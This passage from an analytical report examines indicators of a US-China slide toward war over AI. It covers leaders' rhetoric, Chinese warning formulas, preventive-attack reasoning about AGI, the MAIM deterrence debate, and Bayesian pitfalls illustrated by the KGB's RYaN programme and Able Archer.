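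Changes in complexity perfectly separated the two wars from the three crises that did not lead to war, but that is only five crises. Even if these changes had nothing to do with war, the two worst would have a one in ten chance of belonging to the two wars. Scoring more messages helps less than it seems to, because messages from the same crisis are not independent.

A companion study, *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez, 1977), also covered ordinary speeches. It scored United Nations speeches about the Middle East from twenty years between 1947 and 1976. Speeches generally became simpler in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, and Israel's changed most. But Israeli and Arab speeches were also simple in 1976, and Suedfeld and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected the civil war in Lebanon or a coming major war. Anyone who expected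 another war like that of 1973 would have been wrong. President Sadat of Egypt flew to Jerusalem in November 1977, Israel invaded southern Lebanon in 1978, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979.

Simpler language was also a false alarm before both major Berlin crises of the Cold War, neither of which led to fighting. American and Soviet leaders' language became simpler in the months before each crisis, then more complex again as the crisis continued. Canadian prime ministers also spoke more simply when they settled domestic disputes decisively. Simpler language may therefore show that a leader has stopped looking for a compromise, which can happen even when the leader is not considering war.

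Suedfeld and Tetlock's result looks weaker in larger comparisons. *War Motives*, a set of research slides, matches nine crises that led to war with similar ones that did not. Complexity was lower in the war crises, but a gap that large would appear by chance about 7 or 8 times in 100 if there were no real difference. Power imagery distinguished the two groups much better, particularly after the researchers subtracted references to friendship and warmth. This combined score rose from −8.3 to 3.3 in British and German messages over the course of the 1914 crisis, but fell from 10.7 to −10.5 in American and Soviet messages during the 1962 crisis.

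Eight of the nine pairs showed the expected difference on that score, but the difference was clear in only four. The exception was the United States and Japan, whose language was relatively friendlier in 1941, the year of Pearl Harbor, than in 1939. That case is a reason for caution in treating the warm words from Shenzhen as a sign that conflict is less likely.

In the largest test, a 2024 dissertation titled *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, Morrison used software to score texts by American, British, Russian and Soviet heads of government from the nineteenth century to the twenty-first for complexity. Simpler language was associated with more violence, hostility and deaths in a confrontation, but its association with starting the violence, which matters most for a warning, was not statistically significant.

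*The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (Morrison, 2023), an earlier presentation of the research, reported that leaders spoke in more complex terms during crises that threatened their country with destruction or grave damage. This is some reason to doubt that simple slogans about survival reflect a real emergency.

Automatic monitoring may not work either. *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology* (Suedfeld, 2010) compared human scoring with a computer program, different from Morrison's, on statements by Georgia's president before and during the 2008 war with Russia. Only the human scores followed the rise and fall of tension. Public speeches are also an uncertain guide to private thinking. *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld, 1995) found that American leaders' private statements in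 1962 were significantly more complex than their public ones. Of five studies that made such a comparison, two found a difference and three did not.

Speakers also simplify for reasons unrelated to foreign policy. Canadian politicians use much simpler language in election campaigns than in parliament. American speeches about China before the midterm elections of November 2026 would probably have scored low for complexity anyway. It is more useful to compare a speech with how the same leader normally speaks to the same kind of audience.

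### The warnings China gave before it used force

Chinese official warnings are easier to interpret because the government has repeated them in recognisable forms since 1949. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013), a study for the US National Defense University, ranks them by the authority of the source and the severity of the wording.

The Communist Party's general secretary outranks ordinary Politburo members, who outrank government ministers. A statement in the name of the Chinese government outranks one from the foreign ministry, and both outrank remarks by the ministry's spokesman. In People's Daily, the party's newspaper, editorials outrank "commentator articles", and ordinary signed articles do not officially represent the party.

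China's warnings escalate from "playing with fire", through "China cannot stand idly by" and "China's forbearance has limits", to announcements that it has to counterattack. In the months before China invaded Vietnam, the warnings came from higher-level sources as their wording grew more severe.

| Date | Source | Warning | Days before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 1978 | Foreign ministry protest | Vietnam should not mistake China's restraint for weakness | 102 |
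| 10 November | People's Daily editorial | Vietnam should not "turn a deaf ear to China's warnings" | 99 |
| 13 December | Foreign ministry protest | China's forbearance has a limit | 66 |
| 25 December | People's Daily editorial | Vietnam should not complain later that it had no clear warning | 54 |
| 17 February 1979 | Government statement | China is "forced to counterattack" | 0 |

Godwin and Miller think the December editorial conveyed a decision to use force. An attentive reader would have had almost eight weeks' notice of the attack, but would not have known exactly when or where it would happen. Godwin and Miller found the same kind of escalation before China fought in Korea in 1950, against India in 1962 and against the Soviet Union in 1969.

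They also describe five episodes in which China issued such warnings and did not go to war. In the first, from 1965 to 1968, China's warnings to the United States during the Vietnam War may have helped persuade Washington not to invade North Vietnam. The others concerned Taiwan, in 1991, 1995–96, 1999 and 2003–04. In 1999 Taiwan's president described relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state" relations. China's warnings then became sharper than in any other crisis since the Cold War, and People's Daily published six commentator articles between 7 and 16 September. The warnings dropped off after Taiwan's bid for a United Nations seat failed and President Clinton reassured Beijing.

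Four of the nine episodes ended in fighting. The study's closest case to an unannounced attack is China's seizure of part of the Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974, but Beijing had threatened force over other islands earlier that month.

Outside the periods before those four wars, warnings of this kind appeared in roughly one year in six between 1950 and 2012. That would make them at most about 6 times as likely before a Chinese use of force as in other years. A ratio of 6 would raise a 5 percent estimate of the chance of force to 24 percent. The true ratio is probably lower, because Godwin and Miller did not look for every warning that was not followed by force. Also, none of the wars since Korea was with the United States.

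The source of a warning matters more than its wording. In May 2019, during an earlier trade war, People's Daily hinted that China might cut off rare earths and told Americans not to say they had not been warned. Foreign newspapers pointed out that similar wording had preceded the wars of 1962 and 1979. But this was a signed article, not an editorial, and China did not restrict rare earth exports that year. In July 2022, Xi himself told President Biden that those who play with fire will perish by it. A week later, after Pelosi's visit, China fired missiles over Taiwan but did not attack.

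Harsh language can also be routine. Yu, in *China's Rage Machine*, called Beijing's warnings shortly before Trump's visit "almost ritualistic" and read them as a sign of weakness. The visit went ahead. The commerce ministry's threat of "countermeasures" against the November chip rule was also far milder than the 1978 editorials, since it came from a trade ministry and did not mention force.

China has long issued warnings about borders and sovereignty but has hardly ever threatened force over technology. If it did so over AI, the wording might be unfamiliar, and observers would have to rely more on who issued the warning.

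### Reading newspapers instead of speeches

Newspapers may be a better source than leaders, because journalists report many kinds of evidence and have less reason to bluff. *Early warning signals for war in the news* (Chadefaux, 2014) presents a weekly index of tension for 166 countries, drawn from more than a century of newspaper articles. The index measures how often the news mentions a country together with words such as "crisis" and "conflict". Chadefaux tested it on wars since 1900 using only information available at the time.

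Mentions of conflict rose sharply before wars began. Chadefaux reported predicting a war within the next few months with up to 85 percent confidence, and found some warning more than a year before wars between states. The study is the strongest evidence that public text contains information about coming wars, and unlike most studies of crises, it includes years without crises.

But a high index does not mean an 85 percent chance of war. Suppose a similar index raised an alarm before 85 percent of wars and in 15 percent of peaceful periods. If the chance of war was 1 percent beforehand, it would be only about 5 percent after an alarm. The data also include many small countries with civil wars, and their path to war may differ from that of two nuclear powers.

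Newspapers write about a "chip war", a tariff "truce" and a "battle" between AI models, so a simple word count could rise because a company released a new product. Anyone adapting the method to AI rivalry would need to separate such metaphors from reports of troops and threats, then check that the index still worked on earlier years.

### Words worth taking seriously

A change in standard diplomatic wording is more informative than an angry tone, because officials know the other side will notice it. According to Beijing, Trump repeated in Shenzhen that the United States "does not support" Taiwan's independence. Beijing has long wanted Washington to say it "opposes" independence, and Outlook India noted that he had not gone that far. For AI, a comparable change might be a statement by Xi, or by the Chinese government in its own name, that Beijing would regard a particular American AI programme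 as grounds for using force.

Deadlines are also worth watching, because a government that lets one pass looks weak. On 23 July 1914, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its demands, and it declared war five days later. The United Nations told Iraq to leave Kuwait by 15 January 1991, and the American-led bombing began two days after the deadline. But in November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin, and nothing happened when the deadline passed.

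The threatened consequence should also be specific. "Countermeasures" could mean anything from a new export licence requirement to a blockade, so almost any response would carry out the threat. A government that names a specific action has less room to back down.

Actions that match the rhetoric are stronger evidence of coming conflict than the rhetoric itself. In December 2021 President Putin told his senior officers that Russia had nowhere left to retreat, and two months later he invaded Ukraine. Russian troops were already near the border when he spoke, and without them the remark would have been ordinary nationalist rhetoric. President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983 but signed the treaty on medium-range missiles less than five years later. On Taiwan, an analysis in War on the Rocks argues that observers have made too much of officials' statements about unification.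 Better evidence of a coming attack would be signs that Beijing had put unification ahead of its other policy goals.

As a rough guess, a warning from the top of either government that set a deadline, named a military consequence and came with visible preparations might be 5 to 20 times as likely in a slide toward war as in a managed rivalry. Such a warning would raise a 5 percent estimate of the chance of a slide to between 21 and 51 percent, mostly because of the preparations.

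The absence of such a warning is less informative. Japan's leaders justified their war preparations of September 1941 as "self-preservation", but they did so in secret. A government planning a preventive attack would have similar reasons to keep quiet.

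## Which signs would show that AI itself is driving the danger?

AI would be driving the danger if a government came to believe that its rival was about to gain a lasting advantage from AI and that force could prevent it. There is no public evidence that either government believes both things. Most of the signs visible to outsiders, such as guards at data centres or limits on researchers' travel, could also come from a careful government protecting valuable technology from theft. A threat to attack the rival unless it stopped a particular AI project would be a much clearer sign.

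### The argument for striking first

The argument usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. A government tempted to attack would have to accept four claims:

1. AGI will give its owner a decisive advantage, enough to impose its will on other great powers.
2. The rival will get there first.
3. Whoever comes second will never catch up.
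4. Force can stop the rival at a tolerable cost.

The claims fit together as a comparison of costs. Let *q* be the probability that the rival will gain a decisive lead if nobody stops it, *L* the loss if it does, *s* the probability that an attack would prevent it, and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Waiting costs *q × L* on average. Attacking costs *C*, plus *q × (1 − s) × L* because the attack may fail. Attacking is therefore the cheaper choice only if:

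*q × s × L > C*

The invented scale from the trade example puts the harm from war with a nuclear power at 1,000. Leaders might fear that the rival's AGI would be just as bad. If they see a 30 percent chance of the rival getting a decisive lead, and a 20 percent chance that an attack would prevent it, attacking reduces the expected harm by 60. The attack would then make sense only if the chance of it causing nuclear war was below 6 percent, even ignoring all other harms. If they expected to recover within a few years and put the harm from the rival's lead at 100, the limit would fall to 0.6 percent.

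*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Burdette and Demelash, RAND, 2025) is the fullest study of this problem. Burdette and Demelash identified the variables that create pressure for a preventive attack and considered how each would apply to AGI. Leaders' beliefs matter a great deal in their account. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarized their answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

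Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also suggested that officials who learn what powerful AI might do could become more willing to attack to prevent it. But keeping them ignorant is hardly safe either.

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a later article by Burdette and three RAND colleagues, includes preventive war as one of the six. RAND told its newsletter readers not to worry about any of them. This is a judgment about a situation that has never occurred, but it is supported by the fact that attacking a nuclear power makes sense only if all four claims look fairly convincing.

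### What leaders would do if they believed it

In March 2025 RAND's Jim Mitre told a Senate committee that AGI might bring a first-mover advantage through the sudden appearance of a "decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). A researcher's warning does not show what a government believes. Government spending on protection against such a weapon would be better evidence. For example, China might keep more missile submarines at sea or remove vulnerable computer links from its nuclear command system, and tell its own officers that American AI was the reason. An increase in warheads would be much weaker evidence, because China was enlarging its arsenal before AGI was widely discussed in Washington or Beijing.

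The main objection to the claim is that nuclear deterrence would still work. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that it stops even technologically very powerful states from imposing their wishes on weaker ones. To overcome that deterrence, a country would need AI that could locate almost all of its rival's submarines and mobile launchers, cut the rival's leaders off from their forces, or shoot down whatever missiles survived. Its leaders would also have to trust a system they could never fully test, when a few missed warheads could destroy several cities.

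Chinese leaders may not see AGI as the goal of the competition. A 2026 report by JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical machines. If the bank is reading Chinese policy correctly, Chinese leaders have less reason to panic over an American breakthrough.

A government that expected its rival to reach AGI first would probably try to overtake it before trying to bomb it. Outsiders might see chips and electricity move abruptly from commercial services to one urgent project. But an ambitious government that expected to win would also start such a crash programme. The programme becomes more worrying if it fails, because the government may then see force as its only remaining option.

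China has more reason for this fear than the United States, since researchers in both countries estimate that Chinese models are about six months behind. The leading country could also attack to keep a lead it thought it was losing. But in either case, nobody knows how far away AGI is, so nobody can be sure who is ahead in the part of the race that would matter.

Whether a lead would last depends largely on whether AI can improve itself. On RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller includes "a lot of self-improvement with minimal human involvement" in his working definition of AGI. If AI could do most of the research needed to build its successor, the leading country's AI might improve faster every month, widening a six-month gap. AI companies' claims to have automated parts of their research make this easier to believe, but in late 2026 the gap was not yet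 too wide to close.

Leaders who thought the outcome of the AI race would be final would stop preparing for second place. They might cancel research that would produce results only after the date they expected the rival's breakthrough, or refuse any agreement that ran beyond it. By contrast, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) considers the choices facing policymakers from a phase in which neither country has AGI to one in which both do. Officials who plan for that last phase do not think coming second is final. Their view has a precedent in the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted only four years, partly because of Soviet spying.

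If a state is confident that force would work, its military preparations should reflect that. It might spy on the power and cooling systems of a rival's data centres, and its aircrews might practise attacking large industrial buildings that have their own power stations. Either could also be contingency planning for a war about something else.

Force has a poor record of stopping technology for good:

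- Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear programme.
- Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them.

An AI system is harder to destroy than either, because its owners can keep copies of a trained model in several countries. An attack on a data centre would slow down the next model but leave the existing one intact. Cyberattacks may also achieve less than the attacker hopes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, and names three characteristics that have kept most of them tactical. AI is likely to change all three, though not equally, so future attacks may be less likely to fall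 short.

### Two attacks that governments considered and rejected

The closest precedents come from China's nuclear programme. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied ways of destroying China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb, and sounded out Moscow about joint action. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

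The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, when the two countries were fighting along their border. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how Washington would react to such an attack. Later that month Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, told journalists that the Soviet Union had been asking other communist parties similar questions. Moscow and Beijing opened talks on their border in October.

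Washington and Moscow both feared what China would become and had the means to strike, but they held back because they doubted an attack would be worth the consequences. The preventive attacks on nuclear programmes that did take place, in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, all targeted countries without nuclear weapons.

A government asking third countries how they would respond if it attacked a rival is therefore a sign to watch for. When Moscow asked about attacking China in 1969, its questions became public within weeks, but no attack followed. Moscow may have wanted Beijing to hear about the questions and be frightened into negotiating.

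### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Some people think the vulnerability of AI projects could prevent a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a condition called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) The name copies mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other with nuclear weapons and survive the retaliation.

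MAIM is supposed to work in four steps. A state tries to build an AI powerful enough to let it dominate all others. Its rivals find out, through spying or other means. They threaten to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks at first and physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. Because the state expects the sabotage to succeed, it abandons the project or never starts it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers and are not calling for attacks. They think careful management could make the situation stable.

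Violations are easier to recognize under mutual assured destruction than under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A nuclear attack would be obvious, and retaliation would come afterwards. Under MAIM, the violation is a kind of research, so a government would have to decide in peacetime that its rival's next training run would go too far, and then strike first. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether anyone had crossed the line.

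*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising strategy but cautions that sabotage would probably slow AI down without stopping it permanently, and could lead to military escalation. The paper adds that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable.

RAND researchers have been among the most persistent critics of MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed it shortly after it appeared. Mazarr, who led RAND's study of stable rivalries, later proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He wants the great powers to rely on mutual restraint, reassurance about each other's intentions, and the ability to absorb shocks, instead of threatening preventive war.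 He calls MAIM compelling and credits it with starting a necessary debate, but he disagrees with it about where the danger lies.

According to a more pessimistic criticism from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, if the winner of the race takes everything, each side will rush to switch on an unfinished and unsafe AGI before the other does. The danger would then be a reckless launch, which could happen without any attack.

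RAND's theoretical paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* supports Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on how governments might behave, but not on whether the result would be stable. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly although both would do better by cooperating. In the model, cooperation between the United States and China gives the highest economic growth, but the two end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. The result follows from the payoffs the author chose, so it shows that mutual sabotage is a coherent possibility but not how likely it is.

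The dispute over MAIM affects how to interpret sabotage. If MAIM is right, a cyberattack that spoils a training run could be a limited warning, and the victim might slow down. Someone who rejects MAIM would see the same attack as the first in a series. The victim's response is better evidence than the attack itself. A private protest followed by talks would fit a managed rivalry, while a matching attack on the other side's data centres would fit a slide toward war.

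### Playing out the decision

Since nobody has had to make this decision, RAND has begun asking people to play it out. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), published on 29 April, introduces a game called Breakwater about the AI race between the two countries. It is meant to shed light on three questions:

- When might a competitor use cyberattacks or military force to slow its rival down?
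- How do beliefs about the path and timing of AI development affect what players do and the risks they accept?
- What makes the competition more stable or less stable as it goes on?

The game allows for two motives, securing one's own lead and keeping the other side from reaching AGI first. The questions match the claims in the argument for attack, so repeated plays could show which belief most affects players' choices. For example, if players who expected AGI within a year attacked much more often than players who expected it in ten years, evidence about when leaders expect AGI would deserve more weight.

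RAND sensibly describes its results so far as "initial observations and hypotheses" from early plays. Players risk nothing, and they may attack just to see what the designers have prepared. Even a large number of plays could not show how likely a real president would be to order an attack.

### Signs that usually have an ordinary explanation

Five developments might suggest that a government is preparing for a fight over AI, though each can also happen for reasons unrelated to war.

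| Sign | Ordinary explanation | A version that would be harder to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened, dispersed or defended data centres | Storms, terrorism, and too little electricity in any one place | Missile defences around a commercial site, or an expensive move underground |
| State control of laboratories | Military contracts, safety rules, industrial policy | Officials take over a company's chips and staff and end its commercial work |
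| Sudden secrecy | Commercial competition, fear of misuse | Several rival companies stop publishing within a few weeks |
| Travel limits on researchers | Fear of spying, recruitment or arrest abroad | The government calls home researchers who are already abroad |
| Bans on foreign access to models | Copying, hacking, legal risk | The government cuts off allies too, and offers no way to regain access |

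Secrecy about AI and limits on access and travel have been ordinary for some time, and none of the following steps led to fighting. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and design, citing competition and safety. In July 2024 it blocked Chinese developers from its programming interface. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever they were based.

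At least one kind of restriction was in force every year from 2023 to 2026. By the same reasoning as for export controls, another restriction should raise a 5 percent estimate of a slide toward war to no more than 10 percent.

Secrecy has been a correct sign of a weapons programme at least once. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the physicists who used to write them were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin that April. Physicists had begun withholding papers in 1940, before the United States had a full bomb programme, so at first they were only being cautious. Flyorov could notice the change because scientists had published freely until then. AI companies have kept secrets for years, so a small increase in their secrecy would be hard to notice.

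Even when Moscow drew the right conclusion, it responded with its own bomb programme, so a sudden silence from AI laboratories would be better evidence of a race than of an attack.

Comparisons with the Manhattan Project can mislead too. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, and in his order he likened its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But he gave the job to the Energy Department and its laboratories and invited companies to take part, whereas the Manhattan Project was a secret military programme under an army general. State control would show more clearly in who can give orders to the researchers and who decides what the chips are used for.

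### Can stronger data centres make war less likely?

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the whole US AI ecosystem resilient, so that a rival could not win by destroying a few buildings and would have less reason to try. The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower put missiles in submarines and hardened silos so that some would survive a surprise attack. A country that could ride out an attack did not have to fire first in a crisis, and its rival had less to gain by attacking.

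The other side could see the same construction as a reason to attack before it is too late. Iran built a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which Western leaders exposed in September 2009. By early 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, was warning that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity", in which its programme would be too well protected for Israel to stop. Hardening had given Israel an argument for attacking soon, but Israel did not attack Iran's nuclear sites from the air until June 2025. The United States, which had bigger bombs, struck Fordow nine days after the Israeli campaign began. The plant's protection may therefore also have helped to delay the attack.

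Whether hardening data centres calms or alarms a rival depends mostly on what the rival believes is inside them. Beijing would find tougher American data centres a nuisance if it thought they supported an economy and armed forces much like its own, but if it thought one of them was about to produce a decisive weapon, it would see the hardening as protection for a bid for dominance. Hardening would be even more alarming under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on such projects being open to sabotage to keep the peace.

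The pace of construction also matters. Both countries could spread their computing across many sites over several years without either facing a deadline for stopping the other's AI project. If one country rushed to move its most advanced project underground, its rival would face such a deadline, particularly if there were also claims that AGI was only months away.

A data centre's location is similarly ambiguous. Companies build in remote places because land and electricity are cheaper there. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour remote sites because an attack on them would kill fewer people. A remote data centre could therefore mean that electricity is cheap there or that a government expects an attack.

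### What satellites cannot see

Large data centres are hard to hide. Researchers at Epoch AI, an American institute, use satellite pictures of cooling equipment, together with permits and other records, to estimate how much power a site can use. Outsiders can also see new power lines, fences and missile batteries, and follow the work from month to month.

Pictures of data centres do not show what the chips are doing. The same building can train a new model and answer customers' questions on the same day. Companies can also split a large training run between sites, or get more out of the same chips through better software. An analyst could therefore map every data centre in a country and still be wrong about how close it was to AGI.

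This uncertainty might make leaders hesitate to risk a nuclear war over a threat they could not confirm, or it might lead them to assume the worst. David Frelinger worries about the second possibility. He says in RAND's podcast that because the race is about expectations, there is plenty of room for misunderstanding and "self-induced fears". In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps also blames much of the danger on the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. She argues that faster development could make relations more stable by shortening that period. But faster development would also leave less time to negotiate and to check whether the other side was keeping its promises.

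Checking whether a rival is holding back gets harder as AGI seems to get closer. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two countries that first decide how closely to supervise their own AI companies. Until AGI arrives, they then choose repeatedly whether to show restraint, race openly or cheat in secret. The threat of later punishment helps deter cheating, but it weakens as the time left to punish runs out.

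Suppose cheating brings a one-off gain of 10, and a country that is caught loses 2 every month until AGI arrives. With ten months left, the losses add up to 20, which is more than the gain. With three months left, they add up to only 6, so the country gains by cheating. The figures are invented, but they show why an inspection agreement that had worked for years could fail when the two governments needed it most. It would fail earlier if they wrongly believed that AGI was three months away.

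The model also affects how to interpret state control of AI companies. A government that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that those companies are holding back. The RAND researchers therefore recommend registers of computing power, licences, audits of data centres and compulsory incident reports. From abroad, the first of these measures might look like a state takeover of the industry. Sharing some of the results with the rival would be a reassuring sign, while using the new powers to hide the most advanced project would be more worrying.

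### Demands reveal more than buildings

The clearest sign would be a government demanding, in public or in private, that its rival halt a named training run or close a named data centre by a certain date. A government that fears a particular project has a reason to make that demand, because it would rather have the project stopped than fight a war. Unlike a troop movement near Taiwan, the demand would show that AI was the reason for the danger. If it came with a threat of force, it might be 5 to 30 times as likely in a slide toward war as in a managed rivalry, though this range is a guess with no past cases behind it. It would raise a 5 percent estimate of the chance of a slide to between 21 and 61 percent.

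Fear of AI can also lead a government to ask its rival for help. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that AGI could make conflict more likely and still give the United States and China reasons to cooperate, since neither could deal alone with terrorists or runaway AI agents. A proposal to inspect each other's largest AI projects would show that a government took the danger from AI seriously. It would be a bad sign only if the other side refused and the proposer then began preparing an attack.

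A government that preferred surprise might make no demand and try to hide its part in the attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. Players acting as American policymakers faced a Chinese campaign that exploited public anger about AI, then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage quickly enough to respond. The results suggest that after a fire or power failure at an important data centre, officials might have to choose a response before they knew whether anyone had attacked it. The games are not evidence that Beijing plans such a campaign, because the designers wrote China's part.

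## How should the indicators be combined, and what do they show at the end of 2026?

Adding up warning signs exaggerates the danger when several have the same cause. In the summer of 2022, Xi warned Biden about playing with fire, China fired missiles over Taiwan, and Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks, within about nine days. All three were reactions to Pelosi's trip to Taipei, so anyone who had seen one should have learned little from the other two, even though a checklist could have counted each separately.

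### Five signs or one?

Suppose an observer puts the chance of a slide toward war at 5 percent, then sees five indicators, each three times as likely in a slide as in a managed rivalry. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 19 by 3 five times. The odds become 243 to 19, a probability of about 93 percent.

That multiplication is valid only if the indicators are independent within each condition. In a managed rivalry, seeing one indicator must not make the others more likely, and the same must hold during a slide toward war.

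Now suppose that all five follow from one collision between warships. One government cancels talks, restricts exports, holds a drill, arrests suspected spies and prints furious editorials. Anyone who knew about the collision and the first reaction could have predicted the other four whether or not a slide was under way. Each of those four then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds rise only to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 percent.

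Most real cases fall somewhere between these two. The table assumes that signs with the same cause count once.

| Separate causes behind the five signs | Combined likelihood ratio | The 5% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 14% |
| 2 | 9 | 32% |
| 3 | 27 | 59% |
| 4 | 81 | 81% |
| 5 | 243 | 93% |

The number of separate causes behind the signs usually matters far more here than the weight given to any single sign. A rough test of whether two signs share a cause is to ask whether someone who knew about the first would have expected the second anyway, even in a managed rivalry.

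The events of November 2026 fail that test badly. The Nvidia scandal probably influenced the timing of both the chip rule and the Megaspeed blacklisting, and the chip rule provoked Beijing's threat of countermeasures. A checklist would count an espionage case, two export measures and a hostile statement separately, though they are mostly one dispute.

Reassuring signs can have a common cause too. Two governments preparing for a summit have reason to keep other meetings going, postpone retaliation and soften their speeches. If the summit explains all three, the observer should lower the risk estimate only once, not once for each sign.

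### What Soviet agents had to count

The Soviet Union tried to detect a coming nuclear war with a list of indicators. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, told its officers at a secret meeting that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, found the speech in Ukraine's KGB archives. The programme became known as RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

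In February 1983 Moscow sent KGB stations abroad seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to find out where Western leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held, and what church leaders were doing. They also had to watch the people and institutions that would be involved in deciding to use nuclear weapons, and report at least every two weeks.

Some of these tasks made sense. The National Security Archive notes that activity at missile depots might well have revealed an attack, but it considers many of the other observations very poor indicators. According to the Nuclear Museum, the KGB also treated the price of blood at donor centres and a sharp change in the number of lights on in buildings at night as credible signs. British blood donors were unpaid, so there was no price to track.

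The scheme kept growing. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), lists some of the observations that Soviet and East German intelligence planned to include:

- unusually full car parks at the White House and other government buildings
- officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls at the same time
- museums closing so that staff could move their collections to safety
- farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers
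- banks moving major assets to neutral countries

The Warsaw Pact's intelligence services did not settle the final list of 292 items until 1986. Even if every item was a fairly good indicator, at least one item on a list that long would nearly always be present. If each item had only a 1 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary week, independently of the others, about three would appear in an average week, and only about one week in twenty would have none.

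Moscow also required KGB stations to report alarming information even if they doubted it, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. An officer who left out a rumour presumably risked blame if it proved true. Headquarters therefore received the reports without the officers' doubts, which were often more useful than the reports themselves.

A 1990 American review described a cycle in which anxious leaders asked for more reports, which made them more anxious. The evidence for that cycle is disputed, but the incentive is clear enough.

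### Able Archer and the argument about it

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in a command-post exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters passed messages and practised decisions without sending armies into the field. In the scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe led NATO to use nuclear weapons on a limited scale, then launch an all-out attack.

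Able Archer was the last part of a much larger series of manoeuvres that autumn. Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, lists features that went beyond routine:

- 170 flights brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.
- Commanders moved from their permanent war headquarters to alternative ones.
- Staff practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.
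- Some participants slipped and called flights by B-52 bombers "strikes".

These features matched items on an official Soviet list of what NATO might do before an attack. But one series of exercises explained all four, so an analyst who counted them as independent warnings would have made the same mistake as in the five-indicator example.

Historians still disagree about how close war came. Gordievsky's account is the main source for the claim that Soviet leaders wrongly believed the exercise was cover for a real attack. He remembered an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found it in the archives.

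Some evidence points to real Soviet fear. Soviet air bases in East Germany and Poland became more active during the exercise. Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his unit and others went on "combat alert". Just after the exercise, defence minister Dmitry Ustinov warned that NATO's manoeuvres were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for aggression. The National Security Archive reports that, after examining American intelligence records, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". The CIA's own review in 1984 had been much less alarming.

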